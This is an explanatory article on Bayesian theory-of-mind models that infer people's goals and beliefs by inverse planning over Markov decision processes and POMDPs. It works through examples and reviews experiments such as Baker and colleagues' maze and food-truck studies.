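# Bayesian theory-of-mind models of human action: their basis in Markov decision processes and their limits for predicting goals in real time

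## What are a Bayesian theory-of-mind model and a Markov decision process?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. A Bayesian theory-of-mind model describes this ability mathematically. It specifies how mental states cause actions, and it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to infer the goals and beliefs that probably produced someone's actions. Cognitive scientists developed these models in the 2000s to study how people understand one another, and roboticists and AI researchers have since adopted them for machines that work alongside people. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes the Bayesian approach as the mainstream way to model uncertainty in theory of mind.

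In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot and a person prepare up to 30 meals together, without telling the robot which dish the person had in mind. In this setting, a Bayesian theory-of-mind model has to give the robot a probability for each dish and revise it whenever the person does something, while there is still something worth fetching. This is difficult because many recipes start the same way, as pancakes and muffins do with batter. A robot that guesses at once may bring a muffin tin to someone who wants pancakes, but one that waits until the batter goes into a pan or a tin will have little left to fetch. The person here is the actor and the robot is the observer, though an observer can also be another person.

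We can infer people's goals from their actions only if the two are related. These models therefore assume a principle of rationality, which holds that people tend to take efficient means to their ends, given what they believe. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) described how we rely on this assumption in everyday prediction when we take what he called the intentional stance. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe and want in their position, and expect them to act accordingly. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward where we must.

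György Gergely and Gergely Csibra found signs of a similar expectation in infants. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe an experiment in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer when the circle kept to its curved path than when it went straight, as if the detour surprised them. Infants who had seen the same jumps without an obstacle looked equally long at both paths. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra argue that one-year-olds form this expectation without attributing mental states, by relating the action to its end and to the constraints of the situation.

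### Bayes' rule for goals

For a given situation, the rule reads:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability the observer wants, that of a goal given the actions so far. P(goal) is the goal prior, the probability of that goal before the actor has done anything. P(actions | goal) is the action likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

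Suppose the robot considers only pancakes and muffins, and starts with them equally likely. The person gets out the flour. Both recipes need flour, so the likelihoods match and the probabilities stay where they were. Then the person reaches for the muffin tin. If someone making muffins would do that six times in ten at this point, and someone making pancakes once in twenty, the probability of muffins rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 92%. (The numbers are invented, but Ghose and colleagues update their robot's beliefs in the same way after every human action, with the last answer serving as the prior for the next.)

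The hard part is getting the likelihoods, the six in ten and the one in twenty. A Bayesian theory-of-mind model calculates them. It takes a candidate goal, solves the planning problem that someone with that goal would face, and checks how well the observed actions fit the solution. Likelihoods could also be estimated by watching many cooks and counting what they do, but counts from one kitchen are a poor guide to another with a different layout. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the model's method, inverse planning, to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Inverse planning works back from actions to the goals and beliefs whose plans would have produced them.

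### The Markov decision process

To solve a planning problem one first has to write it down, and most of these models do so as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, each a description of everything about the world and the actor that matters to the task;
- the actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
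- costs C(s, a), or rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

In the mazes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used, the state covers the layout of the maze and the actor's position. The actor has nine possible actions: a step in any of eight compass directions, or staying put. A step always succeeds unless a wall blocks it. Steps cost an amount proportional to their distance, 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. Staying put also costs 1, so the actor can't avoid costs by waiting. The costs stop when the actor reaches the goal.

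Golf can also be modelled as a Markov decision process, with a penalty of 1 per shot and uncertainty about where the ball will land. So can the work of a head chef, where the state includes staff, ingredients, burners and counter space. The chef's goal is harder for an observer to infer, because sending a cook for two eggs is a step towards either a frittata or a soufflé.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Finding a good policy for a particular goal requires the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward, here a negative cost, of taking action a in state s and then continuing towards the goal. Comparing only the immediate costs of actions isn't enough, since a low-cost step may lead into a dead end.

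Q(s, a) = −C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s′) is the value of the next state, meaning the best expected total obtainable from there on. For an actor who always picks the best action, the value of a state is simply the largest of its action values:

V(s) = max over a of [ −C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

with V = 0 at the goal. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, replaces the maximum with an average over the actor's policy, because the actors in that model choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one (softmax choice).

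The equation looks circular because it defines the value of each state through the values of its neighbours. Value iteration solves it by starting with a guess, such as zero for every state, and then recomputing every state's value from the previous guesses. It repeats this step until the values barely change.

Consider a corridor of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end and a reward of −1 per move. After one sweep, every square except the goal has the value −1, which is correct only for the square next to the goal. After two sweeps, the next square along also has its correct value, −2. After four, the values are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and a fifth sweep changes nothing. Correct values spread outward from the goal one step per sweep, but every sweep visits every state, including those the actor will never enter. The solution also applies to only one goal. Moving the goal to the other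 end of the corridor changes where the −1 rewards stop, so the result is a different MDP with its own solution.

### What the Markov property leaves out

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An action's effect on the kitchen, for example, depends on the kitchen's present condition and not on how it got that way.

The Markov assumption is weaker than it sounds. It allows for chance in the world, and the observer must still consider the past, because the goal is hidden and every earlier action is evidence about it. The assumption is convenient because, for a given goal and a policy that depends only on the present state, the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The observer can therefore update beliefs about the goal one action at a time.

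Whether the Markov property holds also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. A pan that has been on the heat for five minutes behaves differently from one that went on ten seconds ago, so a state that records only "pan on stove" violates the property. Adding the pan's temperature fixes this but increases the number of states.

The restriction causes problems when modellers extend it to people. If a policy depends only on the present state and the goal, then two cooks at the same counter with the same goal have the same probabilities for their next action, even if one is halfway through a fixed routine. Ghose and colleagues let their policies depend on the history of the interaction where it matters. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, also go beyond the usual Markovian assumptions and score all of a person's past behaviour jointly. The partially observable version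 of an MDP, the POMDP, drops another assumption of the ordinary MDP, that the actor can see the whole state.

Inverse planning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, a problem in machine learning. Reinforcement learning is the problem of learning how to act so as to collect reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, address the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from optimal behaviour in an MDP. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, because some reward functions, such as zero everywhere, make any behaviour optimal. In their early paper, Baker and colleagues call their framework similar in spirit but more focused on the kinds of goal that people naturally attribute, such as reaching an object, perhaps by way of a particular spot. A prior over such goals narrows the range of possible explanations.

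### Judging like an observer, or predicting the actor

People use these models to explain how observers judge an actor's goal and to predict what the actor will actually do, two purposes that are easy to confuse.

The maze experiments served the first purpose. Participants rated how likely each goal was, and a model did well if its probabilities tracked their ratings. They were watching an animated dot rather than a person. The experimenters introduced the dot as an intelligent alien and laid out its path. A close match to the ratings therefore cannot show that a model would make accurate predictions about a real person walking through a real building. A kitchen robot faces that second test, because its predictions are judged by whether the person is actually making muffins.

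A model can match observers' predictions of how people will act and still be wrong about what people do. Baker states that the framework "does not assume that humans necessarily plan or act rationally" in all circumstances, only that we expect others to. Baker also cites evidence, collected by Rebecca Saxe, that people systematically expect others to behave more rationally than they do. A model that reproduced those predictions exactly would make the same errors about the actor.

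Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, used data from people searching a collapsed office building for victims in the video game Minecraft. Over short stretches, the players frequently violated the rationality assumptions of earlier models. Zhang and colleagues note that players' behavior often fits these assumptions better at a coarser resolution, where an observer tracks which rooms a player visits and ignores the individual steps.

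When people act close to optimally, a good model of the observer is also a good predictor. Baker thinks near-optimal action is plausible in old, well-practised tasks such as finding one's way, foraging, and chasing or fleeing, but leaves this to be tested. People seem less likely to act near-optimally when cooking an unfamiliar recipe in someone else's kitchen.

### Inference in real time

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum open their paper with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs back the way she came. At the moment she turns, there are several possible explanations. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished one errand and rushed off to the next. If she comes out of a café with an umbrella a minute later, it is fairly clear that she turned back to get it.

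That later judgement is retrospective inference, which draws on the whole sequence of actions, including those that came after the moment in question. Online inference uses only the actions so far. Baker and colleagues tested online inference in one experiment by asking people to rate the possible goals when the animation paused, and retrospective inference in another by asking what the goal had been at an earlier point on the path. Csibra and Gergely, in *'Obsessed with goals'*, name on-line prediction and social learning as the main uses of goal attribution in humans. Someone learning a recipe by watching can wait until the dish is done to work out what the cook was making, but someone who wants to help has to work it out while the cook is still preparing it.

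To help someone in real time, a helper must update its estimate of the person's goal before the next useful moment to act. In one *MindZero* example, a helper watches a person set a table and fetches tableware. When the person takes a second plate, the helper revises the probabilities of the goals it is considering. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a helper must reason at every step and settle on a goal early enough to be useful, but not so early that it commits to the wrong one. A wrong guess can be worse than a late one because the helper first works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course.

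A goal prediction can come too late for two reasons. The actions so far may fit several goals equally well, as with the flour, so more computing won't separate them. Or the evidence may be sufficient but the calculation too slow. Ghose and colleagues address the first problem by having the robot steer the person towards points where different goals call for different next actions.

Each Minecraft mission lasted up to ten minutes and contained about 1,000 basic actions, or one every 0.6 seconds. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal argue that Bayesian theory-of-mind models require too much computation in domains of this complexity because they mostly rely on MDPs. An observer that had to solve a new MDP for every victim and doorway a player might be heading for would have about 0.6 seconds to solve them all, unless it had solved them in advance or could reuse a solution over several actions.

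## How does the model infer a goal from someone's movements?

Much of the calculation can happen before the actor moves. In the procedure of Baker and colleagues, the observer plans on the actor's behalf, once for every goal the actor might have, and keeps the results. After that, each movement calls for little more than looking up a few numbers and multiplying them. The steps are:

1. For each candidate goal, solve the MDP to find the action value of every action in every state.
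2. Turn the action values into a policy, which gives the probability of each action for someone with that goal.
3. When the actor moves, look up the probability of that move under each goal.
4. Multiply it by the goal's current probability. Before the first move, this is the goal prior.
5. Scale the results so that they add up to one, then return to step 3 for the next move.

Value iteration handles step 1, and steps 3 to 5 apply Bayes' rule one action at a time. Step 2 needs an assumption about how reliably people act on their plans.

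### Softmax choice

A perfectly rational actor would never step off a shortest path. If the observer assumed perfection, a cook who took one step away from the fridge could no longer be heading for the fridge, whatever happened next. Baker and colleagues avoid this by assuming softmax choice, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

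Q_g is the action value when the goal is g, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The parameter β sets how reliably the actor picks the best action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. An action whose value is one unit lower than another's is e^β times less likely to be chosen, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 2. The softmax rule attributes every unexplained detour to chance, which is a crude account of human error but prevents a single odd step from permanently ruling out a goal.

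The action values depend on β, because an actor who sometimes steps the wrong way takes longer to reach the goal. Value iteration therefore has to update the values and the actor's imperfect policy together until both converge.

### An example on a line

In a simple example, an actor starts at position 5 in a corridor numbered 0 to 10, with goal A at 0 and goal B at 10. The actor can step left or right, each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and both goals are equally likely at first. To keep the arithmetic short, the values here come from the shortest path to each goal.

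If the goal is B, a step right costs 1 and leaves four more steps, so its action value is −5. A step left costs 1 and leaves six more, so its value is −7. Softmax choice gives the step right a probability of exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−7)), or 0.88. If the goal is A, the same step has a probability of 0.12. These figures hold everywhere between the two ends, since a step in the wrong direction always adds two to the total. (Calculating the values for the imperfect policy would raise 0.88 to about 0.92.)

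Suppose the actor steps right, right and then left. After the first step the probability of B is 0.88, and after the second it is 0.98. The step left cancels one of the steps right, so the probability falls back to 0.88. With one fixed goal, the order of the steps makes no difference here, so the probability would also be 0.88 if the actor went left first and then right twice.

Lowering β to 0.5 makes the actor more erratic. A step towards the goal now has a probability of 0.73, and the probability of B is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73 after successive steps. The observer learns less from each step because a step in the wrong direction is less surprising.

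All this assumes that the actor's goal never changes. If it can change, recent steps count for more than old ones. Suppose that before each step after the first, there is a 25% chance that the actor draws a new goal, with A and B equally likely. After two steps right, the probability of B is 0.96. Before the third step, the possibility of a redraw lowers it to 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.85. The step left then lowers it to 0.43, so A becomes the more likely goal.

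| Assumption | After right | After right, right | After right, right, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| One fixed goal, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 25% chance of a redraw, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Only the latest step counts, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

*Probability of goal B on the line.*

### Updating after each step

For a fixed goal, the calculation on the line follows this rule:

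P(g | a₁ … a_t) ∝ P(a_t | s_t, g) × P(g | a₁ … a_{t−1})

The probability on the right is the answer from the previous step, so the observer never has to go back over earlier actions. If the goal can change, the observer first works out how probable each goal is now, given how probable each was a moment ago:

P(g_t | a₁ … a_t) ∝ P(a_t | s_t, g_t) × Σ P(g_t | g_{t−1}) P(g_{t−1} | a₁ … a_{t−1})

The sum runs over the possible previous goals. In the mazes, every step succeeds, so the observer can tell which action the actor took from where the actor went. Where actions can fail, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to the new position.

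Once the policies have been computed, each update takes a table lookup and a multiplication for each goal, followed by a rescaling (plus the sum above, if goals can change). Most of the computation goes into building the tables. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two cartoon characters in a kitchen, a robot and a cube of cheese. The cheese wants to reach one of two floor tiles. The robot may want either tile or neither, and its attitude towards the cheese has five possible levels, from very hostile to very helpful. That makes 30 combinations, each of which requires planning for both characters. Updating 30 probabilities during the animation takes far less computation, but the planning grows quickly as a task gains states and goals.

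### Looking back and predicting ahead

The observer can use the same tables to infer what the actor wanted at an earlier moment. For each goal, the observer combines its probability given the actions up to that moment with the probability of the later actions if that had been the goal. On the line, with a 25% chance of a redraw, an observer who judges as the steps happen gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.96 and 0.43 that the actor wanted B. Looking back after all three steps, the observer gets 0.93, 0.88 and 0.43 for the same moments. The second step right raises the probability that the actor wanted B at the start, and the step left lowers the probability that the actor still wanted B at the second step. If the goal can't change, looking back gives 0.88 for all three moments.

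To predict what the actor will do next, the observer averages over the goals:

P(next actions | past actions) = Σ P(next actions | g) × P(g | past actions)

If the goal is fixed, the probability of B after the steps right, right, left is 0.88. The probability that the next step goes right is therefore 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. A robot that only needs to predict where someone will be in a second can use this figure without deciding which goal the person has.

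### One goal, changing goals or subgoals

On the line, a fixed goal and a changeable one led to opposite guesses after only three steps. Baker and colleagues wanted to know which assumption people make when they watch someone move, and compared four models:

- **M1** gives the actor one fixed goal. Any detour has to be noise.
- **M2** lets the goal change. Before each new step, with probability γ, the actor draws a goal afresh, and may draw the same one again. At γ = 0, M2 becomes M1.
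- **M3** allows subgoals, places the actor wants to pass through on the way to a final goal. The parameter κ is the probability that the actor has one. At κ = 0, M3 also becomes M1.
- **H** is a heuristic that uses only the latest move, and takes the goal to be whatever the actor has just moved towards. Mathematically it is M2 with γ = 1.

(Anyone reading the earlier work should watch the labels. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, call the subgoal model M2 and the changing-goal model M3.)

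A commuter who strays from the shortest way home may have wanted to stop at the market. Subgoals like this can explain detours, but with enough of them an observer could explain any path. M3 limits this through its goal prior. In one of the experiments, a subgoal could be any square on a grid 17 squares wide and 8 high. With κ at its best-fitting value of 0.6, the prior probability of going straight to the goal is about 90 times that of going by way of one particular square. The observer should therefore infer that subgoal only if the detour would be very improbable without it.

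Baker and colleagues used a simpler prior for the final goals, treating every available location as equally likely. People may not start with equal probabilities. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that they favour the easier of two goals, whether or not the other is achievable. In the kitchen, they would initially consider toast more likely than a soufflé.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that an observer can efficiently find the most probable goals under the goal models M1, M2 and M3. Their proof takes the action probabilities as given, so it leaves out the planning needed to compute them. They also show that the problem becomes NP-hard when an actor pursues many goals at once and each action may serve any of them. NP-hard means that a fast general method for this problem would also solve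 a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. Inference stays tractable if the number of simultaneous goals is small.

### Testing the models on people

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with the animated aliens, covering online inference, retrospective inference and prediction. They compared the models' probabilities with the participants' average ratings.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an alien moving on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goal A was in the upper right corner, goal B was in the lower right, and goal C's location varied by condition. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. A trail behind the alien showed its whole path, so participants didn't have to remember it.

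Because the model assumes that people plan their movements, the goal it infers depends on the routes available as well as the route taken. An alien that walks around a solid wall could be heading for A or B, since both routes lead over the top. If the wall has a gap and the alien still walks around it, B becomes less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have cut through. Participants also rated B lower when there was a gap, even though the alien's movements were the same in both cases.

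In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the complete paths, each with an earlier point marked, and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. M1 and M3 assume that the final goal never changes, so they make the same inference for every point on a path, whereas participants' answers varied between points.

The third experiment grew out of a 2005 study in which Baker and colleagues told 16 people that a mouse had learned to run to a piece of cheese. When the mouse kept running through the same unmarked spot on its way, people gradually came to expect that it would do so from a new starting point too. The 2009 version had 23 participants and eight conditions. Participants watched up to four paths to a single marked goal. After each one, they rated two possible paths from a new starting point, one directly to the goal and one through the suspected subgoal.

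| Model | Online inference | Retrospective inference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

*Cross-validated correlations with people's average ratings.*

A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the model's predictions. Since M2 and M3 each have an extra parameter, they could fit the data better just by being more flexible. Baker and colleagues guarded against this by fitting each model to a random sample of the ratings and testing it on the rest. The table gives averages over 10,000 such rounds.

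M1 did badly in the prediction task because it always predicts the direct path. M2 and H needed an extension to make predictions in this task, and still did poorly. Baker explains that M2 can learn that an alien spends half its time heading for the subgoal and half for the final goal, but cannot represent that the subgoal comes first. M3 can represent this order, and it also matched how quickly people became convinced that there was a subgoal. People were more convinced by longer detours and by repeated visits to the same spot from different starting points.

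The best-fitting value of β for the same ratings differed between models. In the online task, it was 0.5 for M1 and 2 for M2. M1 can explain a detour only as the behaviour of a very erratic actor, which corresponds to a low β. M2 can explain the same detour as a change of goal, so its β can be higher, corresponding to an actor who is otherwise fairly reliable. An estimate of β therefore reflects how much of the behaviour the modeller's list of goals fails to explain, rather than how rational someone is in any absolute sense.

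### How much does the planning matter?

Only the online task resembles helping someone in real time, and H came within 0.01 of the best model on it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but all four models made similar predictions for most of the animations. If someone walks straight towards a single object, the latest step is as informative as the whole path.

All of H's large errors in the online task came from trials in which the alien's latest steps were ambiguous but its earlier ones weren't. In these trials, the wall had a gap, but the alien had gone around the wall, and its most recent steps fit A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered that the alien had passed up the gap, while H's ratings for the two were about the same. When the alien then turned clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. M1's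 rating was still higher for A, and M3's ratings shifted only weakly towards B. M2's ratings matched participants' judgments at both points. There were few such trials, but they are the cases in which a helper would most need to identify the goal correctly before the actor makes it obvious.

The near-tie also doesn't show that an observer could do without planning. H ignores the earlier path, but it still computes the probability of the latest move from a solved MDP that includes the walls. The online results show that people's ratings depended only slightly on the earlier part of the path. The experiments didn't test a simpler rule that ignores the walls, such as picking the object nearest to the line the actor is walking along.

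Baker and colleagues also calculated the probability that each model assigns to the paths participants saw. In each experiment, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also best matched people's ratings. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer a type of goal the same way they infer a goal, by asking which would best explain what they have seen so far. The two rankings did not agree much beyond the top model, though. In the online task, H was second best of the four models at matching the ratings but gave the paths the lowest probability.

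Ullman, Baker and colleagues later extended inverse planning to two characters in *Help or Hinder*, to infer whether one was helping or hindering the other. Inverse planning matched people's judgements better than a model based on simple perceptual cues. Chandra and colleagues then used the inverse-planning model in reverse, searching for animations that would lead a simulated observer to the intended conclusion, such as that a robot was being helpful. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between the characters as when the characters had followed their best policies. This is a more demanding test than a correlation, because the model had to produce new movements that people would interpret correctly.

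*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) replaced the moving dots with bodies that have hands and have to account for gravity. Sixty people judged which of two structures someone was building out of blocks. The model plans how to grasp and place each block, simulates what would fall over, and applies softmax choice to whole plans, so that plans that take less kinetic energy are more likely. Its answers closely matched people's. It did better than heuristics that measure how far the blocks are from each finished structure and a vision-language model from OpenAI.

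People may take shortcuts in deciding which goals to consider. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) examined how people guess someone's goal without a list to choose from. The model that best matched their guesses uses an easily computed cue to suggest a few goals, then checks only those by inverse planning. Its overlap with people's guesses was 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for the cue alone and 0.31 for exact inference over every possible goal. The margins are narrow, and the version limited to two goals at a time matched best. If people infer goals this way, they do far less planning than exact inference over every goal requires.

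### What the experiments take for granted

In Baker and colleagues' first two experiments, participants chose among three visible goals, and the models were given the same three. Someone in a kitchen has many more possible goals, and the observer won't have considered some of them. The ratings were averaged over 16 or 23 people, which cancels out individual differences, so a model that closely fits the average may not describe how any one person reasons.

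The change in the best goal prior is a bigger problem for practical use. M2 performed best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, with M3 falling to 0.58 in the retrospective task and M2 to 0.54 in the prediction task. The wording may have contributed, because asking what the alien had in mind at a particular moment suggests that it could have had something else in mind later. An engineer who has to pick one goal prior in advance can't use these results to choose it without knowing which task the observer will face. Combining the priors and using the evidence to choose between them, as Baker and colleagues propose, would help, but it means considering more kinds of goal at every step.

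A close match also does not show how people arrive at their answers. They may apply a general theory of how rational agents behave, or they may imagine themselves in the actor's place and use their own ability to plan. Baker and colleagues think their models fit either account. They suggest measuring how observers plan in a given setting, then testing whether those plans predict how the same observers interpret other people's actions.

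Baker and colleagues name several assumptions of their own:

- The actor's costs depend on the distance travelled to the goal.
- The actor chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their expected value.
- Actions have the effects the actor intends.
- The thing on the screen is an intentional agent. In life, people sometimes have to work this out.
- The actor can see the whole environment.

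Participants were not told about the costs or the choice rule. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people already have such expectations, but say that future research should test this directly. Assuming that the actor can see every wall and goal also keeps the mathematics simple. Such an actor has no false beliefs about the maze, so the observer only has to infer what the actor wants.

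## What changes when the person may be wrong about the world?

Suppose someone moves the flour from the cupboard to the pantry while the cook is out of the room. The cook comes back and goes straight to the cupboard. A person who saw the move would immediately understand that the cook wants flour and thinks it is still in the cupboard. An observer that relies on an MDP cannot reach this explanation because its policies, P(a | s, g), depend on the true state s. In that state the flour is in the pantry, so a cook who wants flour should go there. The observer has to treat the walk to the cupboard as a random error or as a sign that the cook wants something else. If the cupboard also contains sugar, the observer will probably infer that the cook wants sugar.

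The modeller could instead solve an MDP for the kitchen as the cook imagines it. This would work for a cook who is certain and never learns anything new, but not for one who is unsure where the flour is, checks the cupboard and then changes plan.

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in memo, a programming language for building theory-of-mind models. Without memo's "thinks" statement, a programmer can write that someone knows a fact, but not that someone believes a falsehood. They apply this reduced language to a classic test in which a child discovers that a candy box contains a pencil, then predicts what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The reduced language gives the answer "a pencil", the same mistake that three-year-olds systematically make.

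### The student and the food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a model that can represent false beliefs. Their main example is an animated student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. Leaving the office, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

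People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it isn't on campus that day. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that the student hoped for something better, and turning back from the Lebanese truck suggests that the student wasn't looking for Lebanese food, which leaves Mexican. In an MDP, the student would know from the start which truck was in each spot and would have had no reason to walk around the building.

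### Perceiving, updating and planning

Baker and colleagues model the student with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations the actor can make and the probability of each observation in each state. The actor can't observe the full state, so they act on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. The student might think there is a 70% chance that the Mexican truck is behind the building, a 20% chance that the Lebanese truck is there, and a 10% chance that the spot is empty.

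The student sees whatever is in the line of sight, in all directions. Each new view changes the belief according to Bayes' rule:

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement of the trucks, x_t is the student's position, o_t is what the student sees from there, and b_t(y) is the student's degree of belief in that arrangement. As long as the building blocks the view, the student would see the same thing whatever was in the far spot, so the student's beliefs stay at 70, 20 and 10%. When the Lebanese truck comes into view, the belief that it is there rises to 100%. In an earlier version of the model, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published in 2011, the student sometimes fails to notice something in plain sight.

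The student then plans using the belief in place of the state:

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, the sum runs over everything the student might see next, and b′ is the student's belief after seeing it. This is the Bellman equation again, with beliefs in place of states. Because b′ includes what the student would learn, going to look behind the building can be worthwhile even though looking earns no reward, and the modeller doesn't have to add a separate goal of finding out. Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall had a nearby window, the model would sometimes predict that the student goes to the window first.

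### Why beliefs and desires need joint inference

An example with invented numbers shows how an observer reasons about such a student. The Korean truck is two steps from the office. The student can see the far spot from a corner two steps past the truck, and the spot is two steps beyond that corner. Each step reduces the student's reward by 1. Korean food gives a reward of 12, Mexican food 20 and Lebanese food 0.

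Going straight to the Korean truck gives the student 12 − 2 = 10. Going to look gives 20 − 6 = 14 if the Mexican truck is there, and 12 − 6 = 6 if the student has to walk back. If the student thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability p, looking is worth 14p + 6(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 0.5. If Mexican food is worth 30 instead of 20, looking is the better choice when p is above about 0.22. The detour could therefore mean that the student was fairly sure of finding the truck, or that the student wanted Mexican food enough to walk there on a small chance.

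Suppose the observer considers two values for Mexican food and two values of p, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Softmax choice between the two plans, with β = 1, gives the following probabilities.

| Value of Mexican food | Student's belief p | Probability of going to look | Probability of this combination after the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
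| 30 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

After the detour, the observer assigns a probability of 0.80 to the student having been fairly sure (p = 0.8). If the observer then learns that Mexican food is worth only 20 to the student, that probability rises to 0.92, because a less keen student would need more confidence to make the trip. If Mexican food is worth 30, the probability falls to 0.71. An observer who inferred beliefs and desires separately would miss this dependence.

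For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the joint inference as:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

P(o | s) is the probability that the student sees o in situation s. P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how seeing o changes the student's initial belief b₀ to b₁, and P(a | b₁, d) is the softmax probability of action a given the new belief and the student's desires d. The last factor is the prior over b₀, d and s. For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at each step. The student's beliefs can change along the way, but the model holds desires fixed for the whole episode.

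The same formula lets an observer learn about the world by watching someone else. If the observer can't see behind the building either, and the student goes there and doesn't come back, a truck the student likes better than the Korean one is probably parked there.

### Testing the model on people

In Experiment 1, 16 people watched the student in 78 scenarios, which varied the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, the starting point and the path. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives:

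- a version without false beliefs, in which the student always knows where the trucks are;
- a version without action costs, in which walking is free;
- a motion heuristic, which converts movement towards or away from each spot directly into ratings, using weights fitted to people's answers.

In Experiment 2, people inferred a fact about the world, the locations of three food carts, from the student's path. The carts served Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food, and the student was now looking for one of them. Participants knew that the student liked Afghan best and Colombian least, but they couldn't see the carts. The carts could be placed in six ways, and the Afghan and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, so there were 24 possible worlds. For each of 19 paths, 176 people recruited online rated how likely each placement was.

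| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Cart locations (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

*Cross-validated correlations with people's average ratings.*

The version of the model without false beliefs could not predict the belief ratings at all. Removing action costs weakened the predictions almost as much, because a detour is weak evidence of what someone expected to find if walking takes no effort.

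The motion heuristic, however, predicted belief ratings in Experiment 1 about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues object that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within them, and that its weights had to be fitted separately for each experiment. It needed 10 weights for Experiment 1 and 48 for Experiment 2, where it still did much worse than the full model. The heuristic is therefore a poor general account of how people reason about beliefs, but it would have been enough for predicting belief ratings in Experiment 1, without the planning computations.

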